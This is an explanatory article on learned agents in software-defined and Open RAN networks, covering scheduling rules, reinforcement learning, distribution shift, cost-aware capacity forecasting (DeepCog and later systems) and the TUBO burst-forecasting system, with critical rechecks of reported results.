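# AI agents in software-defined networks: service prediction, wireless resource scheduling and reliability risks

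## How software-controlled networks work and where learned agents act

In a software-defined network (SDN), separate, programmable control software directs the equipment that forwards traffic. The name comes from research at Stanford University, and the approach was first shown to work in wired networks. Mobile operators and their suppliers have since applied a version of it to the radio access network (RAN), the base stations and software that connect phones and other devices by radio.

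When ordinary software controls a network, an operator can replace one control program with another. The replacement can be an agent, a program that reads the state of the network and chooses actions on it. A learned agent gets its behaviour from training data, whereas an older control program follows rules that engineers wrote. How much a learned agent can help or harm the network depends largely on where in the network it runs and how fast it has to act.

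### Control software apart from forwarding equipment

In every packet network, the control plane decides where traffic should go, and the forwarding plane (or data plane) moves the packets accordingly. Traditional Internet equipment combines both in the same device. As a result, Kreutz, Ramos and colleagues (2014) wrote in *Software-Defined Networking*, operators configure each device separately, often in its vendor's own commands, and a new routing protocol can take five to ten years to get from design to deployment.

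SDN moves forwarding decisions from individual switches to a controller, a program that runs on ordinary servers and maintains a view of the whole network. The controller writes rules into the switches. In OpenFlow, the best-known interface for this, a switch stores tables of rules, each of which matches certain traffic and specifies an action, such as forwarding or dropping it. If a link fills up, the controller reads the load reports, computes another path and writes new rules into the switches along it. Applications such as firewalls and load balancers run on top of the controller and use its view of the network.

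Engineers call this control "logically centralised". Applications work with what appears to be one network and one controller, but production systems spread the controller over several machines for speed and reliability. By 2014 Google had run such a network between its data centres for three years.

In *Software-Defined Networking (SDN)*, a terminology document from the Internet Research Task Force, Haleplidis, Pentikousis and colleagues (2015) add a management plane, which monitors and configures devices. It may also set forwarding rules, but it does so infrequently and in bulk. The division between fast control and slow management also applies to radio networks, where it largely determines what an agent can do.

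Kreutz and colleagues point out that one misconfigured router can, on rare occasions, disrupt the whole Internet for hours. Central control carries a similar risk because a controller with write access to every switch can spread a bad rule across the network, whether a person wrote the rule or training produced it.

### Open RAN and its three time scales

Older base stations had the same problem as older routers. A typical one paired a radio unit near the antenna with a baseband unit that processed the signals. *ML-Enabled Open RAN* (Kirana, Keyela and colleagues, 2026) notes that each manufacturer used its own hardware, software and version of the link between the two units. An operator who bought one unit practically had to buy the other from the same supplier.

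Open RAN is a RAN with open interfaces, so that parts and control applications from different makers can work together. The O-RAN Alliance, an industry body dating from 2018, writes the specifications. As *Understanding O-RAN* (2022) explains, they split the base station into a radio unit at the antenna, a distributed unit that does the fast, tightly timed work, and a central unit that manages connections and traffic flows. Above these sit two controllers:

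- The near-real-time controller hosts applications known as xApps. An xApp receives measurements from the base stations and, where needed, sends commands back.
- The non-real-time controller hosts rApps. These work more slowly and over a wider area, and they mostly steer the network by passing policies, background information and trained models down to the faster controller.

The typical loop times come from *O-RAN Architecture Description* (2026), the edition of the O-RAN Alliance's architecture published by ETSI, the European standards body. The device counts below come from *Understanding O-RAN*.

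| Where the decision is made | Loop time | Typical decisions | Devices affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base station software | Under 10 ms | Scheduling, beam direction, data rate | From one to about ten |
| xApps | 10 ms to 1 s | Load balancing, handover, shares for each service | More than 100 |
| rApps | Over 1 s | Policies, model management, long-term slicing | More than 1,000 |

The scheduler, which decides which device may use which piece of spectrum at each moment, belongs to the first row. Much of the literature describes xApps that do "scheduling", which can obscure this. At a common 5G setting, the scheduler makes a new decision every half millisecond, so it makes 200 decisions between the actions of an xApp that acts ten times a second. Such an xApp cannot pick the device for each slot, but it can, for instance, fix how much capacity goes to each network slice, a share of the network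 that the operator reserves for a service with its own performance targets.

Researchers would also like to let outside applications act in the fastest control loops. *Zero-Trust Strategies for O-RAN Cellular Networks* (2025) describes a proposed real-time controller for loops under 10 ms, which is not part of the formal specifications. *AI-Native Open RAN* (Barker, Ebrahimi Dorcheh and colleagues, 2026) covers "dApps", which run beside the base station's own functions and have been shown in several demonstrations. For now, a learned program that acts in every slot normally has to run inside the base station's software, so the manufacturer usually builds it.

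ETSI notes that, for the system to be stable, the slow loop must run much more slowly than the fast loop for the same task. Otherwise, the slow controller could act again before the fast one has settled, and so react to an unfinished adjustment. The architecture also requires base stations to keep providing service if the near-real-time controller fails, perhaps with some loss of optimisation. This requirement does not protect against a controller that keeps running but sends bad commands.

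### One downlink transmission

In the fastest loop, a scheduler assigns the radio capacity that carries data from the base station to a phone. The smallest piece it can assign is a resource block. *5 Physical Layer*, part of the general 5G radio description by the mobile-network standards body 3GPP, defines a block as 12 neighbouring subcarriers. With subcarriers 15 kHz apart, a block is 180 kHz wide, and a carrier can hold up to 275 blocks. The scheduler assigns blocks for a slot or part of a slot. A slot lasts one millisecond at 15 kHz spacing and half a millisecond at 30 kHz.

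1. **The device reports signal quality.** The base station sends a known reference signal, and the phone measures how well it arrives. In 4G, under the rule in itecspec's *7.2.3 Channel Quality Indicator (CQI) definition*, the phone reports an index from 0 to 15: the highest setting at which it expects a block of data to fail with a probability of at most 0.1. Some failure is part of the design.

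2. **The scheduler assigns resource blocks.** According to 3GPP's *10 Scheduling*, it takes account of how much data is waiting for each device and what quality of service that data needs, and it may also use the radio conditions. The phone learns which blocks are its own by listening to a control channel. The base station can even interrupt a transmission to one phone to make room for something more urgent to another. The newer 3GPP's *38.300v19.3.0* keeps this downlink procedure.

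3. **Link adaptation picks a data rate.** The base station chooses how tightly to pack the data, from 2 bits per transmitted symbol up to 10, and how much error-correcting code to add. Tight packing carries more but fails more easily. The report is already a little old by then and may be biased, so base stations commonly correct it with an "outer-loop" rule driven by recent successes and failures.

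4. **The device confirms or asks again.** If the phone decodes the block, it sends an acknowledgement. If it cannot, the base station sends more error-correcting information for the same block, and the phone combines this with what it already has.

The block error rate is the share of blocks that fail in step 4. A very low rate may mean that the base station is packing too little data into each transmission.

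### The proportional-fair rule

3GPP's description does not specify how the scheduler should choose among devices. The simplest method is to serve the device with the best signal, which moves the most data but can leave a phone at the edge of the cell with none. Serving devices in turn ignores signal quality. Proportional-fair scheduling is a compromise between the two, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Scheduling in Cellular Networks* (2019) lists it among the most widely used methods.

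*Ultra-Dense Networks* (2017) describes a procedure in which the base station tracks each user's average rate, uses the latest channel report to work out the rate each user could get now, and serves the user with the highest ratio of achievable rate to average rate. If one user could receive 10 units now against an average of 8, and another could receive 4 against an average of 2, the ratios are 1.25 and 2. The scheduler therefore serves the second user, even though the first would have received more than twice as much data.

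What happens next depends on how the average moves. *Variance based Scheduling to Improve the QoS Performance at the Cell Edge* (2012) gives the usual update. For a user who gets the slot,

R(t) = (1 − 1/T) × R(t−1) + (1/T) × r(t)

where R is the average rate, r the current rate and T the length of the averaging window in slots. For everyone else the last term drops out and the average decays. With T = 10 and constant signal quality, the example runs like this:

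| Slot | First user: average, ratio | Second user: average, ratio | Scheduler serves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.00, 1.25 | 2.00, 2.00 | Second |
| 2 | 7.20, 1.39 | 2.20, 1.82 | Second |
| 3 | 6.48, 1.54 | 2.38, 1.68 | Second |
| 4 | 5.83, 1.71 | 2.54, 1.57 | First |
| 5 | 6.25, 1.60 | 2.29, 1.75 | Second |

Over a long run, each user gets about half the slots. A user who gets a share p of the time has an average of p times the current rate, so the ratio of current rate to average is 1/p, and the rule keeps favouring whoever has the smaller share. The averages settle near 5 and 2. The rule takes its name from this kind of allocation, which is proportionally fair because no switch to another feasible allocation would make the users' percentage changes add up to more than zero. For example, a 60/40 split would change the rates to 6 and 1.6, a 20 per cent gain for one user and a 20 per cent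 loss for the other, for a total of zero.

Real signals fluctuate, so the rule does better than taking turns because it tends to serve each user when their signal is strong relative to its usual level. *A Lookback Scheduling Framework for Long-Term Quality-of-Service Over Multiple Cells* (2014) explains that a long window lets the scheduler wait for a high peak, which raises total throughput but delays service to some users, while a short window forces frequent service.

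The basic ratio doesn't include deadlines, queue lengths or forecasts, so a video call about to freeze and a software update that could wait until morning get the same priority if their rates match. Learned schedulers try to account for these factors, and a fair test should compare them with a well-tuned hand-written rule.

### Forecasting demand and choosing actions

These networks use learning for prediction, such as estimating how much traffic a cell will carry in the next ten minutes, and for control, which means choosing how to respond. An rApp may forecast demand over seconds to hours, while an xApp adjusts slices or transmission power within a second. In many designs, the forecast is one of the controlling program's inputs.

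An engineer can score a ten-minute traffic forecast once the network has measured the actual traffic. A scheduler's action has no known correct answer to compare it with, because the log records what happened after the scheduler served the second user, but not what would have happened if it had served the first. Lu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for 6G AI-RAN*, say a main attraction of reinforcement learning is that it needs no list of correct actions, since it trains an agent by rewarding the results of its actions over time.

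Four terms describe the set-up, and the scheduler supplies an example of each:

- The **state** is the situation at a given moment: every device's signal quality, waiting data and average rate so far.
- An **action** is one assignment of resource blocks to devices.
- The **reward** is a number that scores the result, such as the data delivered minus a penalty for late packets.
- The **policy** is the rule that maps what the agent observes to what it does. Proportional fairness is itself a policy, one that people wrote by hand.

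Training looks for the policy with the highest expected total of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount γ, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35 per cent as much as an immediate one. One family of methods estimates a value Q for each action in each state, which is the discounted total expected after taking that action. After every step, the agent moves its estimate a little towards the reward it just received plus γ times the best value available in the next state. If the old estimate was 20, the reward 4 and the best next value 22, the target is 4 + 0.9 × 22 = 23.8, and a learning rate of 0.1 moves the estimate to 20.38. A neural network replaces the table of values when there are too many states to list. Another family adjusts the policy directly instead of deriving it from values. In both families, the agent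 has to try actions whose results it does not yet know, and some of them turn out to be poor, which is why so much training happens in simulators.

The policy an agent learns depends on its reward. If the reward in the two-user cell is the total data delivered, the best policy is to always serve the first user, at 10 units a slot. Training would lead the agent to this policy, which would score very well. If the reward is instead the sum of the logarithms of the two users' long-run average rates, the best fixed split gives each user half the slots, as under proportional fairness. Operators have to choose between these rewards themselves, based on what they think they owe users with weak signals.

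Feedback also comes late. The acknowledgement for a block arrives after the scheduler has moved on to later slots, and other consequences take longer to appear. Giving a slot to one user now may cause another user's packet to miss its deadline many slots later, by which time dozens of other decisions have contributed to the result. xApps face a further delay because, as Barker and colleagues point out, the network's state can change between an agent's observation and the moment its action takes effect.

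The agent also observes only part of the state. A scheduler receives the phone's estimate of the channel but cannot directly measure the interference that neighbouring cells are about to cause. An xApp has even less information because its measurements are sampled, averaged and transmitted before they reach it. For example, a cell's average queue over 100 milliseconds can be the same whether every device waits a little or one device waits a long time. Lu and colleagues conclude that an agent in the near-real-time controller faces a "partially observable" problem in practice. The usual remedy is to give the agent a memory of recent observations, from which it can infer some of the missing information.

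### When conditions differ from training

A distribution shift is a difference between the conditions a model is trained under and those it is used under. If X is the input and Y is the outcome, their joint distribution is P(X, Y) = P(X) × P(Y | X). A shift can change P(X), which is how often each input occurs, P(Y | X), which is how likely each outcome is for a given input, or both.

When a concert fills a cell that normally runs half empty, the inputs to a prediction model change. A model trained on ordinary weeks to predict packet delay from load has hardly any examples at 95 per cent load, so it has to extrapolate, even if the link between load and delay has not changed. *Lightweight PID-Based Drift Mitigation for Cellular Traffic Forecasting* (2026) lists crowds at events among the causes of drift in mobile traffic, along with changes in movement, demand for services and infrastructure.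 It adds that drift can affect particular cells while the network as a whole looks stable, so a check on network-wide totals may well miss it.

The relation between inputs and outputs changes when the same input comes to correspond to a different output. *A Representation Learning Approach to Feature Drift Detection in Wireless Networks* (Tziouvaras, Bertalanič and colleagues, 2025) used data from 25 Bluetooth nodes in a campus park to estimate a transmitter's position from the strength of its signal. For one node and one position, readings ran from −102 to −78 dBm in winter and from −108 to −82 dBm in spring, when leaves weakened the signal (values closer to zero are stronger). The same reading may therefore correspond to different positions in winter and spring. The paper classifies this as "feature drift", which it defines as a change in the inputs alone. That label seems too narrow, because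 the relation between reading and position also changed, and the paper defines a separate category for cases where both change.

A change in a model's inputs can be detected without knowing the outcomes. *Machine Learning for QoS Prediction in Vehicular Communication* (2023) applied the Page-Hinkley test, a standard statistical alarm for changes in a data stream, to a model from a suburban area and detected drifts in its test data. Such an alarm does not show whether the model's predictions have become worse. If only the relation between the inputs and the outcomes changes, the inputs can look normal, and the change can be detected only once the outcomes arrive.

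Both examples so far come from outside the network's control software, but a controller also changes the conditions it measures. *Performative Prediction* (2020) formally analysed predictions that alter what they predict. In a mobile network, for example, a model might forecast little traffic in a cell, so the operator assigns the cell less capacity. Downloads then slow down, video apps drop to a lower resolution, and the measured traffic falls, which makes the forecast look accurate. Conversely, if a model predicts congestion and the network prevents it by moving devices to neighbouring cells, the useful forecast is recorded as an error.

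For a learned scheduler, the effect starts on the first day of use. If its training data came from a network under the proportional-fair rule, that rule produced the queues and averages in the data. The new policy serves users in a different order, which creates different queues, some of which may not appear in the old data. Other applications on the same network can also change the conditions. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes how retraining on fresh data, the natural response, can turn into a cycle in which each new model shifts the conditions again and soon needs replacing. The aim in this line of work is an equilibrium, where a model performs best under the conditions its own use creates.

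## Forecasting demand before assigning capacity: the 2019 agent proposal and the cost of errors

*AI Agent in Software-Defined Network* (2019) proposed placing learned agents in different layers of an SDN to forecast demand for network services and then schedule resources to meet it. The *IEEE Internet of Things Journal* published the article online in October 2019 and in print in July 2020. The agents replace the conventional methods for both tasks because, according to the article, conventional scheduling struggles to keep up with the number of devices joining the network.

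A simulation tested the accuracy of the forecasts and the quality of the allocation. According to the abstract, the network ran more efficiently, and users' service quality and the "resource hit ratio" (undefined, but presumably the share of requests for which resources are ready) "may be improved". The full article requires a subscription, and the abstract does not include any figures or identify the algorithm or baseline. It supports the claim that the design worked and looked promising in simulation, but does not show how large the gain was or whether it would carry over to a live network.

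### The forecast-then-assign loop

Other systems with the same basic design have left a much fuller record. In a typical one, a controller revises the capacity of a network slice, say one that carries a video service, every five minutes:

1. The network measures how much traffic the slice carried in each recent interval.
2. A model forecasts demand for the next interval, either as a single number or as a range of values with probabilities attached.
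3. The controller turns the forecast into an amount of capacity.
4. The controller reserves that amount, which may consist of radio capacity, bandwidth on a link or computing power in a data centre. Inside the base station, the scheduler still decides which phone gets which resource block.
5. When the interval ends, the network records the traffic. The new figure feeds the next forecast and, later, the next round of training.

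If the slice ran out of capacity, the record in step 5 shows how much traffic the network carried but not how much users wanted to send. Statisticians call such data censored, and a model trained on them can underestimate demand where shortages are common.

Much of the research focuses on step 2 and assumes that a better forecast leads to a better allocation. Step 3 matters too, because it is expensive for the controller to simply reserve whatever the model forecasts.

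### Why the best forecast is the wrong capacity

Engineers usually train a forecasting model to keep its errors small in both directions, so demand exceeds the forecast about half the time, and a controller that reserves exactly the forecast amount runs short just as often. *DeepCog* (Bega, Gramaglia and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a week of YouTube traffic. The forecast follows the traffic closely, but an operator relying on it would have been short of capacity most of the time.

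Assigning too little capacity leads to stalled videos, compensation for broken service agreements and, eventually, lost customers, while assigning too much leaves equipment idle and wastes electricity.

Suppose each unit of shortage costs c_short and each unit of excess costs c_excess. Let F(C) be the probability that demand is at or below the capacity C. If the operator adds one small unit of capacity, it avoids a shortage cost when demand is above C, which has probability 1 − F(C), and pays for an idle unit otherwise. The expected saving from the extra unit is

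c_short × (1 − F(C)) − c_excess × F(C)

Adding capacity pays as long as this is positive. It reaches zero where

F(C) = c_short / (c_short + c_excess)

The capacity with the lowest expected cost is therefore a quantile of demand, the level that demand stays below with a given probability. Economists call this the newsvendor problem, after a seller who must buy the day's papers before knowing how many people will want one. *What is the Value of Censored Data?* (2026) gives a short proof. If q is the ratio on the right, the expected cost equals a constant plus (c_short + c_excess) times the integral of F(z) − q from zero to C. Since F never falls as z increases, extra capacity lowers the cost until F reaches q and cannot lower it afterwards. The proof assumes that both costs grow in proportion to the error, but it does not require demand to follow a bell curve.

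For example, suppose demand is normally distributed with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, and the shortage cost is 9 per unit and the excess cost is 1. The ratio is 9/10, so capacity should be set at the 90 per cent quantile, which is 100 + 1.28 × 20, or about 125.6.

| Capacity | Chance of shortage | Average shortage | Average excess | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (the mean) | 50% | 8.0 | 8.0 | 79.8 |
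| 125.6 (the quantile) | 10% | 0.9 | 26.6 | 35.1 |
| 150 | 0.6% | 0.04 | 50.0 | 50.4 |

125.6 is a poor forecast, with an average absolute error of 27.5 compared with 16.0 for a forecast of 100, but reserving 125.6 costs less than half as much as reserving 100. Ranking forecasting models by their average error can therefore pick the wrong one for assigning capacity. The last row shows that too much caution also raises the cost, since a capacity of 150 almost never runs short but costs more than the quantile.

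### DeepCog: training on the cost itself

DeepCog was an early system that trained a neural network to account for these unequal costs. DeepCog outputs the capacity to reserve, so it combines steps 2 and 3 of the loop.

Bega and colleagues used traffic from 470 4G base stations in a metropolitan area of about 100 square kilometres, with several million users. They treated ten services, including YouTube, Facebook and Snapchat, as separate slices. Every five minutes, the neural network used the previous 30 minutes of traffic to produce a capacity for the next five. They trained it on two months of data and tested it on another two weeks.

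DeepCog's neural network uses a structure from image processing, treating each base station as a pixel in a 47 by 10 grid. Such networks work best when neighbouring pixels behave similarly. Base stations at two distant railway stations can have more similar traffic than two adjacent ones, so DeepCog places base stations with similar traffic histories close together in the grid, rather than arranging them by location.

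Its cost function differs from the one in the derivation above. Each interval with a shortage incurs a fixed fee, however small or large the shortage, while excess capacity costs a constant amount per unit. A single parameter, α, gives the fee as a number of excess units. (The training method cannot handle a flat cost with a sudden jump, so the implementation adds slight slopes.)

Under a fixed fee, the simple quantile rule no longer holds. Capacity should rise until the fee times the probability density of demand at C equals the excess cost times F(C), so the right quantile depends on how spread out demand is. In the worked example, a fee of about 103 gives the same capacity as before, 125.6. If the standard deviation then halves to 10, the quantile rule still gives a shortage rate of 10 per cent, but the best rate under the fixed fee drops to about 4 per cent, because each extra unit of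 capacity now reduces the chance of a shortage by more. Which cost function is right depends on the contract, and an operator whose customers suffer more from a long outage than from a brief dip would probably want neither in its pure form.

The tests compared DeepCog with a forecast that reused the previous week's traffic at the same hour, two published deep-learning predictors, and DeepCog's own network trained on ordinary absolute error. DeepCog cut costs by at least half relative to allocation based on state-of-the-art traffic predictors. At α = 2, the paper reports a gain of 273 to 381 per cent over the best competing method. This must be how much more that method cost than DeepCog, since a saving cannot exceed 100 per cent.

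Reserving the bare forecast is a weak baseline because any sensible operator would add a margin. Bega and colleagues also tested fixed margins. With a margin of 5 per cent of peak traffic, costs were roughly 140 to 400 per cent higher than DeepCog's. With the best fixed margin, which can only be identified in hindsight, the gap shrank to between almost nothing and about 60 per cent, depending on the service and the data centre. Much of DeepCog's advantage therefore came from finding a margin of the right size, and the rest presumably came from varying it over time.

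The margin of spare capacity also depends on the data centre's place in the network. Traffic is smooth at a core data centre, which combines demand from all 470 base stations, but comes in bursts at one near the antennas that serves only 11. DeepCog had to reserve proportionally more spare capacity near the antennas, and its total operating cost was about three times as high there as at the core, even though the test used a lower fee for shortages there.

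### What followed in 2025 and 2026

Some later studies examine how much of the gain requires special training. In *Goal-oriented probabilistic forecasting for dynamic PRB allocation in 5G networks*, Larumbe-Lizarraga, Pereira and Vaca-Rubio (2026) used the quantile rule with the same 9 to 1 cost ratio as the worked example. They trained models on the pinball loss, which at this ratio penalises each unit of under-forecast by 0.9 and each unit of over-forecast by 0.1. A model that minimises this loss learns the 90 per cent quantile directly.

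The data came from real 5G antenna beams, the directions in which a cell transmits. The models learned from five weeks of data on 150 beams, then forecast hourly demand a week ahead on 450 other beams in weeks 6 and 11. The two simplest baselines were SARIMA, a classical seasonal model, and an LSTM, a neural network with a memory of past inputs. DeepAR and TFT are newer neural forecasters that estimate a range of outcomes.

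| Model and training | Capacity reserved | Cost, week 6 | Cost, week 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SARIMA, ordinary | Forecast | 0.117 | 0.155 |
| LSTM, ordinary | Forecast | 0.133 | 0.135 |
| LSTM, estimates a distribution | 90% quantile | 0.081 | 0.139 |
| DeepAR, estimates a distribution | 90% quantile | 0.084 | 0.114 |
| DeepAR, pinball loss | 90% quantile | 0.082 | 0.121 |
| TFT, pinball loss | 90% quantile | 0.075 | 0.116 |

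In the headline result, TFT reduces the cost by 43.6 per cent, from the LSTM's 0.133 to 0.075. The paper calls the LSTM its strongest simple baseline, but SARIMA had a lower cost in week 6, and against SARIMA the reduction is about 36 per cent. Most of the reduction seems to come from the choice of quantile. An LSTM with ordinary training had a cost of 0.081 when it reserved capacity at its 90 per cent quantile, and switching DeepAR to the pinball loss reduced the cost by only about another 2 per cent.

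The safer capacity uses more energy. Allocations based on the plain LSTM forecast were low enough to let equipment sleep about 28 per cent of the time, while those based on TFT never were. The 9 to 1 ratio is an assumption about operators' priorities, not a figure from any operator's accounts, and a different ratio could change which model ranks best.

In *CENTILE*, Zhang, Hou and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by reporting shortages and excess separately. They replayed hourly traffic from a national internet provider and set each hour's capacity at a forecast quantile. A common operator rule, based on a weighted average of recent traffic, ran short in 20.5 per cent of hours. CENTILE cut this to 9.0 per cent with a similar amount of excess capacity. Its advantage in plain forecasting was much smaller, with an error only about 7 per cent below that of repeating the last observed value.

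The quantile rule works only if the model's probabilities are right, a property called calibration. When an operator reserves the 90 per cent quantile, shortages should occur in about 10 per cent of intervals. With CENTILE, they occurred in 9.0 per cent. With Chronos-Bolt, a general forecasting model not trained on this traffic, they occurred in 13.1 per cent at the same quantile. An operator can check calibration on past data before letting a model reserve capacity, and this check is more informative than the average error.

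Changing capacity can also be expensive in itself. The group behind DeepCog took this up in a later system, which Alcalá-Marín, Bega and colleagues (2025), in *AZTEC+*, describe. A newly created virtual machine in a public cloud takes more than 50 seconds to start, and up to two minutes in the worst case, and moving existing resources between slices causes delays too. AZTEC+ therefore works at two speeds. At long intervals it fixes a dedicated capacity for each slice and the size of a shared pool, and within each interval it divides only the pool. (Agents that learn to divide capacity among slices by reinforcement learning belong to a different line of work.)

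DeepCog cost 2.7 to 4.4 times as much as AZTEC+ when reconfiguration was cheap, and from about 9 to more than 30 times as much at the highest reconfiguration price. This gap is partly a result of the test's design, because DeepCog's training did not include reconfiguration costs. A comparison with exponential smoothing, a decades-old statistical method, is more informative. DeepCog's squared forecast error was 0.017, compared with 0.14 for exponential smoothing, yet Alcalá-Marín and colleagues found that DeepCog could cost as much or more overall when starting and moving resources was expensive.

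Older statistical methods can also improve neural forecasters. In *The TES framework*, Lo Schiavo, Garcia and colleagues (2026) divide recent traffic by a smoothed average before passing it to the neural network, which makes busy and quiet periods comparable. At a single base station, the average can fall close to zero overnight, and the first burst of traffic afterwards then produces forecasts that are far too high. To address this, they automatically set a minimum value for the average. The hybrid improved results by 4 to 40 per cent across three tasks, including capacity allocation.

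All these systems fix the purpose of the forecast in advance, but an operator may need the same forecast for several decisions. *Goal-Oriented Time-Series Forecasting* (2025), from Huawei's Paris research centre and École Polytechnique, notes that switching off base stations depends on accurate forecasts of low traffic, while allocating transmission power depends on accurate forecasts of both lows and peaks. Its method lets the user wait until after training to choose which range of values is important.

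### When demand moves and the capacity does not

Every quantile comes from past demand, so it can be wrong once demand changes. In the worked example, suppose the mean rises from 100 to 130 and nobody notices, so capacity stays at 125.6. The margin of 25.6 covered ordinary fluctuation around a known mean, but the shift of 30 is larger, so average demand now exceeds capacity. Shortages occur about 59 per cent of the time instead of 10, and the expected cost rises from 35 to about 99. That is more than the expected cost of 80 under the old demand with no safety margin. A controller using the new mean would reserve 155.6 and bring the shortage rate back to 10 per cent.

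The week 11 results from Larumbe-Lizarraga and colleagues show a milder version in real traffic, after four weeks without retraining. TFT's cost rose by more than half, and DeepAR with ordinary training now had the lowest cost. The paper explains that the pinball loss ties a model closely to the demand pattern of its training period. The two versions of DeepAR fit that explanation, but the LSTM that estimated a distribution does not, because it had ordinary training and its cost rose by about 70 per cent, the most of any model in the test. Switching back to the ordinary loss therefore doesn't reliably protect against such changes. The paper still recommends TFT at this cost ratio if the operator retrains it periodically, which leaves open how the operator would notice a change between rounds of training.

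## Traffic forecasts under sudden bursts and gradual change

A burst of traffic can end before an operator has time to retrain the forecasting model, so the system must predict the burst or switch to a safer method. After a lasting change in demand, forecasts stay inaccurate until someone corrects the model. *Joint Clustering and Prediction of the Quality of Service* (2026) lists sudden, gradual, incremental and recurring changes in wireless networks. A method that handles one kind of change may help little with another.

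### TUBO: a separate model for bursts

*TUBO* (Yuan, Xue and colleagues, 2026) describes a forecasting system from the University of Edinburgh for wide-area networks, which connect distant sites rather than phones and base stations. The system forecasts a demand matrix. For a network of N sites, this is an N × N table in which the entry in row i, column j is the traffic that site i sends to site j during one interval. The traffic between two sites usually differs by direction, because a site that hosts popular content sends far more than it receives.

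An SDN controller can use the traffic matrix for traffic engineering, which means choosing paths for the traffic between each pair of nodes so that links do not overload. A reactive controller bases these choices on traffic it has already measured, while a proactive one uses a forecast of the next interval.

TUBO treats the traffic d between two sites as a burst if

d − μ > 2.576 × σ

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of that pair's traffic over a window of recent intervals. If traffic followed a bell curve, about 0.5 per cent of values would pass this test. The share was 2.21 per cent in data from Abilene, an American research network, 1.29 per cent in GEANT, its European counterpart, and 0.84 per cent in CERNET, a Chinese one. Bursts are rare but can be enormous. Abilene's median demand was 9.19 Mbps and its largest was 119,319 Mbps, about 13,000 times as much.

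The test compares traffic with its own recent past, so it flags spikes but soon stops flagging a lasting rise. Suppose flat traffic jumps to a new level and stays there. When a share p of the window is at the new level, that level is √((1 − p)/p) standard deviations above the window's mean, whatever the size of the jump. This falls below the 2.576 threshold once p passes about 13 per cent. With a window of 128 five-minute intervals, the length Yuan and colleagues used to measure computing requirements, the new level would stop counting as a burst after 80 minutes.

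The system then works as follows:

1. **Separate the bursts.** TUBO removes bursts from the history that trains the ordinary forecasting models. It keeps a second history of ones and zeros, which records only whether each interval contained a burst.
2. **Predict whether a burst is coming.** A separate neural network reads the ones and zeros and gives a yes or no for the next interval.
3. **If yes, use live measurements.** The controller ignores the forecast and works from the traffic it has just measured.
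4. **If no, choose a forecasting model.** TUBO has four types of neural network, each trained with three ways of scaling the data, and uses the one that appears most certain about the current input.

TUBO runs each network several times with random parts switched off and treats a wide spread in the predictions as a sign of uncertainty. A network's predictions can agree and still be wrong, so a calibration step adjusts the spread to match the network's actual errors. Calibration raised the correlation between spread and error from 0.29–0.43 to 0.50–0.62. The spread is therefore a useful but rough guide, since even a correlation of 0.62 accounts for less than 40 per cent of the variation in error. TUBO chose Crossformer, the best single network, for 48 to 59 per cent of inputs and divided the rest among the other three.

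Step 3 is a fallback, a simpler method that takes over when the learned one looks unreliable. Its weakness is that it uses the latest measurement, which comes from before the burst. The burst model predicts that a burst is coming but not how large it will be. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the controller could set aside extra bandwidth, but they do not explain how much would be enough, and their published algorithm only switches to the measurement.

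### Where TUBO's large ratios come from

Yuan and colleagues trained TUBO on 60 per cent of each data set and tested it on the rest. They report an average absolute error of 1.4 Mbps, about a quarter of the 5.6 Mbps for earlier deep-learning methods.

Those methods had learned from data that still contained the bursts, and a few huge values can distort a neural network's training. Removing the bursts cut the error of one baseline, an LSTM, from 64 to 8 Mbps on Abilene. Removing them made no difference on CERNET, where traffic is smoother. Choosing among models further lowered the average error, by up to half compared with using Crossformer for every forecast. Much of the advantage on Abilene therefore comes from cleaning the data, which an operator could do without the rest of TUBO.

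The comparison omits a baseline forecast that repeats the last measured traffic matrix, which is a serious gap because CENTILE only narrowly beat that method on its own traffic data. It is also unclear how the test scores intervals in which TUBO predicts a burst and therefore gives no traffic forecast. If those intervals are excluded, part of the improvement comes from skipping the hardest cases.

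According to the abstract, TUBO improves total throughput by 9 times over reactive routing and 3 times over routing on the best earlier forecasts. In the detailed results, however, these ratios compare the throughput lost relative to a controller that knows the next traffic matrix exactly. The table gives the median losses behind the largest improvements.

| Routing goal | Reactive routing | Routing on ConvLSTM forecasts | Routing on TUBO forecasts |
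|---|---|---|---|
| Carry the most traffic | 16% | 5.22% | 1.7% |
| Carry the most traffic at low delay | 16.64% | 6.57% | 4.01% |

In the first row, the loss falls by a factor of nine, but the network carries only 17 per cent more traffic, rising from 84 to 98.3 per cent of the ideal amount. Compared with the earlier forecasts, it carries under 4 per cent more. These gains would still be worthwhile for an operator with expensive long-distance links.

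The reactive baseline, SMORE, was also weaker than it might have been. SMORE is a published scheme designed to spread each pair's traffic over several paths and adjust the shares as demand changes. In this test, each pair had a single shortest path, so SMORE could not move traffic away from a busy link. A fairer baseline would use the same optimiser as TUBO but run it on the latest measured traffic matrix instead of the forecasts. Comparing the two results would isolate the effect of forecasting.

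### Accuracy when bursts are rare

TUBO predicts with up to 94 per cent accuracy whether a burst will occur. But if only 3 per cent of intervals contain a burst, a program that always predicts "no burst" is 97 per cent accurate while missing every burst.

Yuan and colleagues also report the share of real bursts that TUBO caught, which makes it possible to work out the false alarms. On Abilene, bursts made up 3.37 per cent of the cases in this test, so 10,000 predictions would include 337 bursts. TUBO caught 92.51 per cent of them, or 312, and missed 25. Its overall accuracy of 93.89 per cent implies 611 mistakes, and the other 586 must be false alarms. The same arithmetic for all three networks gives:

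| Per 10,000 predictions | Abilene | GEANT | CERNET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bursts caught | 312 | 275 | 136 |
| Bursts missed | 25 | 17 | 21 |
| False alarms | 586 | 685 | 1,093 |
| Accuracy of TUBO | 93.9% | 93.0% | 88.9% |
| Accuracy of always answering "no burst" | 96.6% | 97.1% | 98.4% |

TUBO scores below the useless program on all three networks, but it detects between 86 and 94 per cent of bursts. The tradeoff is many false alarms, as only about one alarm in three is real on Abilene and one in nine on CERNET.

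Frequent false alarms may be a sensible choice here. A false alarm does little harm because it makes the controller fall back on the latest measurement, as a reactive controller always does. A missed burst is worse because it leaves the controller planning for ordinary traffic. Frequent false alarms would be a poor choice if each one reserved expensive spare capacity.

Abilene's 12 sites form 132 ordered pairs, so these rates would produce about 12 alarms in every five-minute interval, of which about four would be real. The fallback has to work pair by pair, because if one alarm switched the whole network to live measurements, the controller would hardly ever use a forecast.

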